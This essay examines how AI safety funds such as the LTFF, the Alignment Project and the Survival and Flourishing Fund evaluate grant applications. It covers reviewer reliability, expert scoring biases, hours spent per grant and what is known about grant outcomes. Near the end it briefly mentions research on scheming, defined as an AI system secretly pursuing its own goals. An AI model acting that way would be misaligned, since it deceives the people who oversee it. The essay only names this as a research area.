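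The same sample could help the fund choose between studying applications for longer and discussing them. With a reliability of 0.2 and a 30% approval rate, the two managers would reach opposite decisions on about 37 of the 100 applications. The first manager could take a random half of those and spend another five hours on each, doing interviews and checking references, without learning the second manager's score. This would cost about $5,600. If the extra work rarely changed the first manager's mind, the fund would do better to pay for second readers.

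The two managers could discuss the other half of the applications, and a third manager would then review them without seeing any of the scores. If the discussions usually ended at the senior manager's original score, but the third manager was no more likely to agree with that score than with the junior manager's, the fund would do better to average the two scores than to hold the discussions.

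## Can small funds judge technical research?

A second reader improves a decision only if they can follow the research. Small AI safety funds receive proposals ranging from mathematical theories of agency to experiments on the internal workings of language models, and few fund managers can follow all of them.

### Why the proposals are hard to judge

Results can take years, and some research concerns AI systems that don't exist yet. In spring 2019, the LTFF recommended $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan to work on a framework that would let future researchers prove what a particular AI system can and cannot represent internally. Even if he succeeded, the fund might not learn for a decade whether anyone needed the framework. Linch Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in September 2023 that people working on the long-term future get worse feedback than people in most fields, and Zhang expected the fund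 to keep making mistakes.

Researchers also disagree about which problems matter. In the same 2019 round, Alex Turner, a computer science PhD student, asked for money to continue his work on impact measures, which are ways to define and limit how much an AI system changes its surroundings. Oliver Habryka recommended the $30,000 grant, but wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's report that such work was very unlikely to make much progress on what he considered the core problems, and several researchers he had spoken to agreed. He supported Turner partly because Turner read maths textbooks systematically, asked for criticism early and explained new ideas clearly. Habryka also relied on other researchers he trusted, who were excited about impact measures. Without them, he would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none. He could not have worked out which group of researchers was right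 by spending more time on the application.

Four years later, according to Zhang, projects that excited one LTFF manager still sometimes looked useless to others. One of Zhang's colleagues thought managers disagreed more often about governance, outreach and forecasting, where the path to impact is less direct. Technical research may therefore not be the hardest kind of work for a fund to judge.

Many applicants have no publications, so a manager has to guess how good they will become at research. An LTFF manager said in the same session that the main expected benefit of many marginal grants was the chance that the applicant would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research. For these grants, a careful technical review would therefore assess the project, which matters less than the applicant's potential.

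Some safety research could also speed up progress in AI capabilities. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford won a grant from the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), to make the results of AI training more predictable and easier to steer. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, they will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance, which companies building stronger models would also want. To weigh the safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities, a reviewer needs to know what AI companies can already do, and the application is unlikely to include that information.

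### Researchers as part-time managers

The LTFF relied on managers who did technical research themselves, but *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* describes its trouble recruiting alignment researchers. Zhang thought a fund didn't need a field's top scientists. In describing the ideal LTFF chair, he argued that people who are quite good at a technical field can understand new work quickly and broadly, and that without them, mediocre scientists or non-technical people would end up setting the research agenda. He ruled himself out mainly because he couldn't promise to be reliable enough, but also because he thought his technical understanding was too shallow. His argument draws on the history of science funding, which he said he had not studied.

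Lowering the standard for managers from excellent to quite good makes recruitment easier, but a handful of managers would still cover only a few areas. They could not easily get help from a larger funder either. Bergal said in the same session that Open Philanthropy had one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants.

### How specialists score new ideas

If a fund did have a specialist for every proposal, its decisions would depend on how specialists score. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They worked with a US medical school that was holding a competition for research ideas on hormone-related diseases, the first step towards $1 million in seed grants. Each of 142 researchers at the school scored 15 of the 150 short proposals from 1 to 10. The research team assigned the proposals at random and concealed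 the names of applicants and evaluators. They measured how close each evaluator's expertise was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject terms with those of the evaluator's publications.

Evaluators were harsher on work close to their own. Those whose work was furthest from a proposal scored it about 0.86 points higher than those whose work was closest, after accounting for differences between proposals and between evaluators. If the effect were as large on the LTFF's scale, it would nearly equal the rise in the fund's bar between 2022 and 2023. A fund with a specialist in interpretability but none in agent foundations could therefore be too generous to agent foundations, because nobody there would notice the flaws.

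Li found the opposite at the NIH, where reviewers' familiarity with an applicant's work raised the applicant's chances. But NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them in committee, so they could favour people as well as ideas.

The medical study provides only indirect evidence that specialists judge better, because Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of the proposals' true quality. When they ranked the 150 proposals by the closest experts' scores instead of the average of all evaluators, proposals moved by about 32 places. Noise in individual scores could explain a shift of that size. Differences between proposals explained 26% of the variation in scores, which implies a reliability of about 0.2 for one evaluator after correcting for chance. With that reliability, ranking by one evaluator chosen at random would move proposals by about 35 places.

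When Boudreau and colleagues removed some of the noise from the experts' scores, the experts' ranking of the best proposals differed even more from the wider group's. This suggests that experts saw differences between proposals that others missed, though not that they were right about them.

The study also found a penalty for novelty. It measured novelty by how many pairs of a proposal's subject terms had never appeared together in the medical literature. Based on 689 scores for proposals from inside the school, the most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points or so lower than the least novel. The most novel fifth accounted for most of the drop, while a little novelty raised scores. The study couldn't rule out that highly novel ideas are worse on average. But if evaluators were misjudging them, adding more evaluators wouldn't help, because they would tend to share the mistake. An AI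 safety fund would face the same difficulty with a new research agenda.

### Asking outside experts

Few fund managers could have judged Nikhil Kunapuli's 2019 application to the LTFF on their own. He wanted to study how organisms and ecosystems survive mutations and changing conditions, and use the findings to understand how AI systems could explore safely and stay reliable in unfamiliar situations. Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended the $30,000 grant, wrote that the research directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with Kunapuli. Zhu added that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the foundations of alignment, would assess the quality of Kunapuli's work.

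Zhu gave the same assurance about Srinivasan, with whom he had cofounded a company, and about David Girardo, who also received $30,000. Together the three grants made up nearly a tenth of the round.

MIRI's researchers were to assess the work after the fund had paid for it. Their assessments could help the LTFF decide whether to renew a grant or trust Zhu's taste, but could not prevent a bad first grant. One MIRI researcher had recommended Girardo beforehand, but Zhu mentioned no similar advice about the other two. For $30,000, it may still make sense to pay first and ask experts later, because finished research is easier to judge than a plan. The choice of experts matters, though, because MIRI's approval would have meant little to someone who doubted its view of which problems were important.

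Experts from outside AI safety can have the opposite problem. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". A machine learning professor with that attitude could judge whether an experiment would work but might reject the reason for doing it. A fund would get more from that professor by asking only about the method.

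Even a long list of volunteers may not include the right expert. Scott Alexander's 2025 grants programme covered many fields and had volunteer specialists for each, including three for AI. About 100 other people offered to help, but he didn't call on them because no grant clearly matched their expertise, according to Astral Codex Ten. He still had to decline some proposals because he couldn't evaluate them deeply enough. The volunteers he used looked at shortlisted applications, so they could not help a good technical idea that had missed the shortlist.

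### Credentials and nominations

A fund can also rely on someone else's earlier selection. Many participants in the MATS training programme applied to the LTFF in 2023 to continue their projects, and the fund's managers considered these applications better than usual. A manager can't learn in three hours everything that a mentor learns from working with someone for months.

But the MATS credential does not help a fund choose among participants when many apply at once. It also does not show whether the research is worth doing, since mentors favour their own agendas. Zhang's typical marginal applicant had a mentor who liked the project, but the fund managers did not. A fund that required the credential would also repeat the programme's mistakes, because it would reject anyone MATS had wrongly turned away.

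FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, has a grants programme funded by $12 million from Open Philanthropy. It considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, citing "limited evaluation capacity" on its *Grantmaking* page. This saves FAR.AI from reading hundreds of weak applications, and someone who understands the field has already vouched for each candidate.

The rule mostly hurts people whom no suitable expert knows, or whose ideas don't belong to any expert's field. FAR.AI can't count the good researchers it misses this way, because they never apply. The four grants on the page all went to university researchers for work on topics such as attacks on language models and explaining the decisions of superhuman chess and Go programs. Four grants are too few to show a pattern, but these researchers would probably have been among the easier ones to evaluate from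 an ordinary application. FAR.AI seems to regard the rule as temporary, since it planned to invite public proposals in selected research areas.

### The Alignment Project's staged review

The Alignment Project gives £50,000 to £1 million per project, so its smallest grants are about the size of a small fund's. Its first round received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describe how the review was meant to work.

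| Stage | Who did the work | Planned time | Applications left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short application | Research Sponsors, after eligibility checks | About 1 week | 101 of 800+ |
| Revision of the proposal | Applicant with a Research Sponsor | About 4 weeks | 101 |
| Full assessment and decision | Independent panel, then a selection board | 3–5 weeks | 60 |

Applicants first wrote up to 500 words on the problem and their approach, 500 on what they would produce and when, and 200 on the budget. They also listed five relevant pieces of earlier work. The Research Sponsors, specialists in the subject, checked whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce usable results, and whether the team could deliver it. They then helped shortlisted applicants improve their methods, plans and budgets.

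AISI planned for eight to ten weeks between the first deadline and a decision. It did not state the number of reviewers in its guidance or grant announcement, and did not report how long the stages actually took.

The Research Sponsors did not sit on the final panel, because AISI wanted to avoid "advocacy bias". Someone who has spent a month improving a proposal may want it to succeed. At the LTFF, by contrast, the manager who investigated an application also scored it.

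The Alignment Project still rejected about seven in eight applicants based on a short form. At 20 minutes each, 800 forms would take about 267 hours, or a week's work for seven people. This differed from an ordinary quick review because specialists made the first cut, whereas Alexander's specialists came in after it.

A small fund could copy this process only if it rejected most applicants early. Suppose the first reading takes 20 minutes and each shortlisted proposal takes 14 more hours (five of coaching and three from each of three reviewers). The Alignment Project's round would then need about 1,700 hours, a little less than a year's work for one full-time person. But the LTFF made 263 grants from 878 applications in the year or so to March 2023. If 59% of its shortlisted applicants had succeeded, as they did at the Alignment Project, it would have needed a shortlist of about 443 and some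 6,500 hours. Five managers working five hours a week would provide only a fifth of that in a year. At $60 an hour, the work would cost about $390,000, or 4% of the money granted, but the fund would also have had to find the specialists.

The Alignment Project also avoided many of the applicants whom small funds find hardest to judge. Lead applicants normally needed an employment contract with a host organisation, although AISI offered to help match independent researchers with a host. The project would not pay for training, and it warned career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. Its coaching would also be less suitable for judging beginners, because the panel might not be able to tell which good ideas in the final proposal were the applicant's own.

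### What a short review can judge

| Proposal | What a few hours can usually settle | What usually stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar experiment by someone who has done similar work | Whether the plan, budget and past results fit together | How much the result will matter |
| A stipend for a newcomer | Whether they have started work unprompted, and what a mentor thinks of them | How good a researcher they will become |
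| A new theoretical agenda | Whether the applicant knows earlier work and can explain what is new | Whether the idea is sound and addresses an important problem |
| Work that could also improve AI capabilities | Whether there is an obvious danger | Whether the benefit to safety is larger |

A small fund can judge a familiar experiment reasonably well if one of its managers knows the method. It can also make a fair guess about a newcomer, because the most useful evidence is about the person and doesn't take much technical knowledge to assess.

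Judging new theory or dual-use work takes a specialist, and even a specialist may only be able to say whether the argument is coherent. For theory, the fund can make a small first grant and pay a specialist to review the results. If it gives $10,000 for three months and then buys five hours of review at $200 an hour, the review costs a tenth of the grant and the specialist has finished work to judge. This would not help in every field. One LTFF manager, asked about metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress, was unsure how anyone could tell whether a researcher was making any. This approach is also unsafe for work that might speed up AI capabilities, because the researcher may publish the results before the specialist reads them.

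## Are small grants evaluated worse than large ones?

A $1,000 specialist review costs a tenth of a $10,000 grant but only a thousandth of a $1 million one, so funders can more easily afford to study large grants closely. Whether small grants are therefore evaluated worse depends on whether "worse" means fewer hours per grant, fewer hours per dollar, or less good done with the money.

The available figures suggest that small grants get fewer hours of evaluation each than large ones, but more hours per dollar. There is very little evidence about which do more good.

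### Hours per grant and per dollar

In the September 2023 question session with Zhang and colleagues, Oliver Habryka estimated that the LTFF operated on about 1.5 FTE, or 2,700 hours a year. That works out to about 3 hours for each of the 878 applications in roughly the year to March 2023, or 10 hours for each of the 263 grants, including time spent on rejected applications. The fund gave away about $3,400 per hour of work.

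Habryka's estimate may be too high. Five managers working the five hours a week the fund asked for would have supplied only 1,300 hours, or 5 hours per grant and one hour per $7,000 granted. His figure may also include guest managers and part of Caleb Parikh's time.

The time spent per application also varied widely around these averages. Bergal reported that between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, and 50.0% of those that managers didn't reject at a glance. So managers rejected about a quarter at a glance. If each of those took ten minutes, the rest got about four hours each on average. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that some unusual grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, so an ordinary application probably got less than that.

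Muehlhauser forecast $30 million in grants for a new Coefficient Giving grantmaker's first year, though he thought more than $100 million was plausible. The $30 million forecast implies $16,700 in grants per hour of work, which is the clearest figure for large grants. At that rate, a $1 million grant gets 60 hours, six times as long as the LTFF spent on its average grant, for 29 times as much money.

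Habryka guessed that an Open Philanthropy team that funded community building made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff, while the LTFF made about 250 with 1.5. That is 28 to 41 staff hours per grant for Open Philanthropy's team. Another participant guessed that Open Philanthropy's grants for the long-term future were 10 to 20 times as large as the LTFF's. If that was also true of this team, it gave away between $8,000 and $25,000 per staff hour.

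| Funder | Hours of work a year | Hours per grant | Dollars granted per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, 2022–23, at 1.5 FTE | 2,700 | 10 | $3,400 |
| LTFF, 2022–23, five managers at five hours a week | 1,300 | 5 | $7,000 |
| Open Philanthropy's community-building team, 2023 | 12,600–14,400 | 28–41 | Perhaps $8,000–$25,000 |
| New Coefficient Giving grantmaker, 2026 | 1,800 | 60 for a $1 million grant | $16,700 or more |

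All of these numbers are rough. Habryka first estimated that the Open Philanthropy team had three or four staff and handled 50 to 100 grants, which would have meant 54 to 144 hours per grant. He corrected himself after another participant questioned his figures. Open Philanthropy also sometimes counted a whole programme as one grant where the LTFF would have counted many.

The Coefficient figure is a forecast from a recruitment post in 2026, when funders may have been working differently. One commenter on the post had the impression that AI safety funders were investigating grants less rigorously than a year before. The $30 million also covers quick renewals as well as slow searches for founders. If a new grantmaker spent a third of their time on other work, as Hazell thought he had, 1,200 hours would be left for grants, or $25,000 granted per hour.

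Funders also rely on one another's evaluations. Linch Zhang said that he spent less time checking for some risks, such as damage to reputations, when Open Philanthropy had already funded a project. The LTFF's 2,700 hours don't include this work by other funders.

These problems could greatly change the size of the gap but are unlikely to reverse it. The LTFF's whole team would have had to work a combined total of about 10 hours a week to have given away $16,700 an hour.

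It would make little sense for funders to all spend the same number of hours per dollar or per grant. If Coefficient spent as many hours per dollar as the LTFF did, it would need about 165 full-time grantmakers for its planned $1 billion in 2026, but Hazell estimated that there were 30 to 60 in the whole world. If the LTFF had spent as many hours per grant as Open Philanthropy's team, it would have needed four to six full-time people. At the LTFF's rate of $60 an hour, they would have cost 5% to 7% of the money it granted. The LTFF could have afforded that, but an extra hour is generally worth more on a larger grant, so it had no reason to match a funder whose grants were so much bigger.

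### An outside comparison of two funds

Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, evaluated the LTFF and a fund run by Longview Philanthropy in 2023. Longview's fund made fewer and larger grants, generally to bigger organisations. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) found that Longview spent more time on each grant than the LTFF did and had less room to improve its process. For one technical grant, Longview's staff consulted two independent experts, discussed the case with a previous funder, and made some of the money conditional on the first year's performance.

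Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* found that the LTFF had strong applicants and a good basic process, but that it needed to record more and better reasoning for its grants and answered applicants too slowly. Giving What We Can attributed both problems mainly to the fund's difficulty expanding its staff as applications increased.

It found no justifiable reason to give an extra dollar to one fund over the other, and did not conclude that Longview made better grants. It recommended both funds and planned to split its own fund's money equally between them. Townsend had once suspected that some of the LTFF's smaller grants did more good per dollar than a typical Longview grant, but gave up that view after studying both funds.

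That result is weak evidence that the two funds were equally good, because the study had little chance of detecting a difference. It took about 10 researcher-days per funder, including planning and correspondence. Townsend saw the reasoning for only some of Longview's grants, and saw only one grant that Longview had considered thoroughly and declined. The report describes comparing results with forecasts for only one grant, an older one, whose recipient did at least as well as Longview had predicted. Giving What We Can had also helped create Longview's fund and written the fund's public reports, a conflict of interest that Townsend disclosed.

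### What became of the LTFF's early grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked directly at grant outcomes, a year before his experiment with Open Philanthropy's grants. He chose the LTFF's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds so that grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He searched for each grantee on Google and two forums, then judged how each grant had gone compared with expectations.

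| Outcome | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,800 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,500 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,700 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** | **$34,900** |

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected. If the six with very little information all failed, the success rate was 48%, and if they all succeeded, it was 74%. Sempere at first assumed that grantees he couldn't find much about had probably failed. When he followed up on some of them, he learned that several had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work.

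He also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of conflicts of interest. If those were included, the success rate could be anywhere from 39% to 79%.

Sempere published only two of his individual assessments. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the videos had led viewers to become researchers or donors.

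The other assessment covered a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow. The grant was hard for a non-Russian to evaluate, so Sempere relied largely on the organiser, who said it had kept the centre running until it could support itself. He judged that the grant had been as successful as expected.

These ratings are weak evidence of value for money because they compare each grant with what was expected of it. A grant that achieved little can be rated above the best one in the round if less was expected of it. The sample also included community projects like the Moscow centre, and it dates from when the LTFF made far fewer grants and published long explanations of them. It can't show how well the fund chose grants in 2023, when one manager and a chair decided most applications.

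Sempere kept the rest of his assessments private, but shared them with some LTFF managers, a few of whom found them at least somewhat useful. He thought a negative public review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, particularly if he had got the facts wrong. This is an obstacle to evaluating small grants in public, because the grantee is often one person, and a critical review can do more harm to a graduate looking for a first research job than to an organisation with twenty staff.

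He was surprised that neither the LTFF nor one of its large donors had already done such a study. Two years later, Zhang said that funders lacked the careful retrospective evaluations and detailed estimates of different grants' worth that a more competent set of funders would have. The LTFF's closing notice in 2026 gave no figures on how its grants had turned out.

The public record of evaluations is no better for large AI safety grants than for small ones. Sempere's 2022 exercise included some large grants, but its nine grants were too few to compare large with small, and participants disagreed widely about several of them.

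### Success stories and insiders' guesses

Without systematic evidence, people tend to argue from examples. Hazell cited the first $250,000 for what became the MATS training programme as evidence that grantmaking has a strong track record. That was a very good grant, but he chose it because it succeeded. He said he couldn't share many of the most impressive successes he knew of because they were sensitive, so readers can't compare them with the failures.

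MATS is also an awkward example for comparing small and large grants, because both a large funder and a small-grant fund supported it. The $250,000 came from the field's largest funder and was well above what a small-grant fund typically gives. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal also lists MATS among seven LTFF grantees that stood out to her. If both funders claim the full value of the programme, they count it twice.

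People choose examples of failure in the same way. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post wrote that Coefficient's grant to OpenAI looked fairly terrible in hindsight. Even if that is right, a donor can learn no more about large grants in general from one bad one than about early grants from MATS.

Zhang guessed that the LTFF's marginal grants did at least as much good per dollar as those of any other reasonably large funder concerned with the long-term future. He called this a low-rigour guess, and he was assessing a fund he worked for. For 2021 and 2022, when the LTFF was trying to match Open Philanthropy's funding bar, he expected LTFF managers and Open Philanthropy staff each to think their own grants were better. Each group would be judging by the views it had used to choose its grants.

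By mid-2023 he was more confident that the LTFF's marginal grants were better, because it had run short of money and raised its bar for funding. The grants could be better even if its managers were no better at evaluating applications. A fund that can afford only its ten favourite projects will usually get better average results than one with the same judgement that can afford fifty.

Zhang also said that other funders had given the LTFF money to distribute, but that as far as he knew the LTFF had never done the same for them. He considered this weak evidence in the LTFF's favour, and joked that it could equally mean the LTFF was power-hungry or not humble enough.

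### Why small samples reveal so little

If a few exceptional grants produce most of the value, the average result in a sample of a fund's grants depends on whether the sample includes one. For example, if an exceptional grant is worth 50 times what it cost and every other grant achieves nothing, a fund that finds exceptional projects 3% of the time gets $1.50 of value per dollar, compared with $1 for a fund that finds them 2% of the time. The better fund does 50% more good per dollar.

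If a researcher examined 23 random grants from each fund, the number Sempere assessed, the better fund's sample would contain no exceptional grants about half the time. It would contain more exceptional grants than the worse fund's sample about 36% of the time, the same number about 42% of the time, and fewer about 21% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the researcher would need about 3,800 grants from each fund, more than four times as many as the LTFF ever made.

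Comparing ordinary success rates requires fewer grants, but the fund with the lower rate may still produce more value per dollar. If 80% of a fund's grants succeed and each success is worth what it cost, the fund gets 80 cents of value per dollar. If only 20% succeed but each success is worth ten times its cost, it gets $2. Sempere put the LTFF's success rate at 30% to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, but acknowledged that the fund might be taking about the right amount of risk.

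The same difficulty affects Zhang's opinion of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He thought it made more bad grants than the LTFF and had seen no evidence that it made more excellent ones to compensate. But in the example above, a fund could be 50% better for years before anyone could tell from its exceptional grants.

### What a fair comparison would need

A simple comparison of results would probably favour large grants even if evaluators judged both kinds equally well. Sempere found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better. Large grants usually go to organisations with such experience, while many small grants go to people who are trying something for the first time. A fair study would therefore compare grants from the same year and area of work, and separate renewals from first grants.

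A study comparing how well small and large grants are evaluated would need to follow rejected applicants as well as funded ones. A fund can get good results because good people apply, because it has little money and a high bar, or because its managers choose well. Only the last depends on evaluation, and the best sign of it is that approved projects turn out better than rejected ones from the same pool. A small-grant fund could test this directly by funding a few randomly chosen applications that narrowly missed the bar. Twenty grants of the LTFF's average size would cost about $690,000. Twenty grants of $1 million would cost $20 million, so a large funder would probably have to study rejected projects that found money elsewhere, which is less reliable because another funder chose them.

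People from outside both funds should rate the results after about three years, without seeing the scores the applications originally received. The raters should include researchers who disagree about which problems matter, since a group that shares one funder's tastes would tend to prefer that funder's grants. They could rate the work first, and someone else could then divide its value by its cost.

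The raters would also have to ask what would have happened without the grant. Townsend thought money given to the LTFF was more likely to support projects that would otherwise go unfunded, while Longview's grants more often replaced money from another funder. When a grant replaces another funder's money, its value depends on what that funder does with the money it saved.

Projects that grow also make it hard to divide credit between funders. Suppose a $35,000 grant starts an organisation that later receives $2 million from a large funder and does $5 million worth of good. If both grants were necessary, each funder could claim the full $5 million, so the study would need to set a rule for dividing the credit before anyone sees the results.

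A study of 100 small and 100 large grants, with two people each spending four hours on every grant, would take 1,600 hours and cost $96,000 at $60 an hour. That is almost 3% of the money in the small grants, but about 0.1% of the money in the large ones if those averaged $1 million, so it would make more sense for a large funder to pay. The study could reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points in success rates, such as 50% against 70%.

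A study of randomly sampled grants could not reliably compare how often small and large grants produce something exceptional. Researchers could learn more by asking many people in the field to nominate the best projects of the period, investigating every nominated project, and then checking a random sample of the remaining grants. This would use the raters' time better than a purely random sample, but the total number of exceptional grants would still be small. This method would also miss some little-known successes, like the unpublished work that Sempere found only by following up.

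EA Funds has also agreed to an outside evaluation of its Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page already counts it as a positive signal that the LTFF's managers gave the new fund roughly $1 million that they could have granted themselves. That shows some confidence in the new team, though the managers also wanted to keep a place where people with early projects could apply at any time.

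By early 2027, few of the new fund's projects will have had time to succeed or fail, so the evaluation will have to focus on how the fund makes decisions. EA Funds could make a later study of outcomes much easier by recording the hours spent, the score and a forecast for every application, including those it rejects.

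## How evaluation limits shape which agendas are funded

A fund that recorded the applications it rejected could see which research agendas it tended to turn away. Without such records, outsiders have to rely on managers' descriptions of their own decisions and on lists of the grants they made. The managers were fairly clear about which kinds of grant were hard to make, but outsiders mostly have to infer how that affected particular agendas.

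### From hard grants to neglected agendas

| Limit | What insiders reported | Likely effect on agendas (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Little time | The LTFF favoured individuals over new organisations, and familiar theories of change over novel ones | Agendas that one person can pursue gain, and those that are slow to explain lose |
| Reliance on a larger funder | Managers leaned on Open Philanthropy's view of new organisations | The small fund repeats the larger funder's preferences |
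| Too little expertise | One manager relied on references to fund theory he couldn't follow | Difficult agendas get money mainly through people with a reputation |
| Legal friction | The fund's head narrowed what he would consider | Policy advocacy and start-ups lose more than university research |

Rebecca Kagan described the first two limits in her comment on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. One of the two preferences in the first row can favour an agenda while the other counts against it. Agent foundations mostly needs stipends for individual theorists, which are quick to evaluate, but its theory of change takes a long time to explain. A new organisation that wants to run standard safety tests is slow to evaluate, but its theory of change is quick to explain. Short reviews could therefore help or hurt either one's chances of funding.

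Funders sometimes backed difficult work that they lacked the expertise to evaluate. The LTFF's April 2023 payout report describes a $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy, who is trying to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers both humans and AI (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the grant, had engaged little with the theory and hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him simply. He relied on good references and on comments by Kosoy that suggested she understood the alignment problem deeply.

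Habryka also recommended $220,000 for Alex Turner, whose work on impact measures he had funded with reservations in 2019. He still disagreed with Turner's choice of directions, but thought the fund's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years. Turner kept finding more than Habryka expected in approaches Habryka had thought fruitless, and Habryka especially wanted to reward work that showed his own view had been partly wrong.

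These two grants are good evidence that a manager can set aside his own view of an agenda. But the fund had paid both researchers before, and other people could vouch for them. A newcomer with an equally difficult idea would have had neither advantage, so a fund that works this way may support unfamiliar agendas only when it already knows the people proposing them.

Relying on a larger funder's judgment matters most when that funder has strong preferences. Two months before the end of 2024, Open Philanthropy's website listed roughly $28 million in technical safety grants for that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Much of that money followed a call for proposals on that topic, and the list was incomplete. The next year's call was broader, but Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP research areas* (2025) still marked some of its 21 areas as favourites and set a high bar for others. An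 LTFF applicant working in a disfavoured area might therefore have lacked Open Philanthropy's support for reasons that had little to do with the project's quality. A manager who took that lack of support as a sign of poor quality would have unintentionally copied Open Philanthropy's ranking of agendas.

The manager might also have passed over projects only because Open Philanthropy had not yet reviewed them. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, said a shortage of grantmakers had held back its work in the area for a year or two. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. An organisation may lack an Open Philanthropy grant because it failed a careful review or because it never had one.

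Even if smaller funders did not defer to Coefficient Giving, its preferences would still largely determine how total funding is divided among agendas. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, compared with $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $6 million through Manifund and $3 million from the LTFF. If Coefficient had moved 1% of its money, about $4 million, from one agenda to another, the change would have been larger than everything the LTFF gave that year.

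Legal friction is also a limit, but one that more managers wouldn't remove. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh reported that most of the fund's grants were comfortably within what its host charity could do, but that some of the others put the charity's reputation at risk. He didn't say which agendas lost out. Academics whose universities could receive the money probably had an easier path than independent researchers, start-ups or policy groups. The Transformative AI Fund still accepts applications from all of these groups, and its host is trying to make their applications easier to handle.

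### What the published grants show

The LTFF made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, averaging about $37,000. A fund with little time would make small grants to individuals, but making such grants was also the LTFF's purpose. It also made some large grants to young projects, including $316,000 to the MATS training programme and $200,000 to three founders building a prediction market.

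The public list is also incomplete. Bergal and colleagues left out 52 grantees (about one in six) who had asked for privacy. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, 2024) left out another 13, who had received $529,819. If people doing unusual or politically sensitive work are more likely to ask for privacy, the list makes the fund look more conventional than it was.

Manifund's regrantors put much of their money into the same few projects, even though they don't have to persuade a committee and so might make more varied choices. Manifund lists 146 of their grants from April 2025 to June 2026, worth about $2.0 million. Just over half of the money went to eight projects, seven of which had more than one regrantor. Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors.

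Some grantmakers gave outside their own specialty. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gave away about $450,000. He gave $200,000 of this to Forethought and only about $22,000 to two interpretability software projects and a workshop. Marius Hobbhahn had wanted to fund individuals who study scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Instead, he gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs online forums and an event venue.

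The regrantors already knew the organisations they funded, so these needed little investigation, although Kagan's account suggests that busy evaluators would avoid organisations. Two of Lightcone's four backers gave partly because it had trouble getting money from the usual sources, so the regrantors weren't simply copying large funders.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund published what each of its panels recommended in 2025, which makes the effect of choosing different evaluators easier to see. The Main panel had six members, and the Freedom and Fairness panels had three each. Panels often backed applicants from outside their own theme.

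| Recipient | Main panel | Freedom panel | Fairness panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS, which studies intelligence in natural and social systems | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity group | $754,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 |
| Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 |
| Seven grants for agent foundations and related theory | $634,000 | $691,000 | $0 |

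The Main panel directed about $15 million and the Freedom panel about $14 million. Across the 88 recommendations on the public list, the correlation between their amounts was about 0.03. This low correlation overstates their disagreement, because the list leaves out the applicants whom every panel rejected. The panels also talked to each other, so one could leave a project to the other. Conflicts of interest may explain some gaps. MIRI, whose president, Nate Soares, was on the Main panel, received $46,000 from that panel and $1.56 million from the Freedom panel.

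The theory grants totalled about $1.67 million, or 5% of the round, including $342,000 from a portfolio that averaged all the evaluators' views. The Main and Freedom panels each gave this work between 4% and 5% of their money. The Fairness panel directed $1.8 million and gave it nothing. This wasn't a mistake, because the organisers had asked that panel to think about fairness. But an agent foundations researcher evaluated only by its three members would have received nothing, however much time they spent on the application.

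None of these lists can show that a fund is biased against an agenda, because they leave out rejected applications. Suppose a fund makes 60 interpretability grants and 6 agent foundations grants. If 150 people applied for interpretability grants and 15 for agent foundations grants, the fund approved 40% of each group. If 60 people applied for agent foundations grants instead of 15, the fund approved only 10% of them, but its list of grants would be the same.

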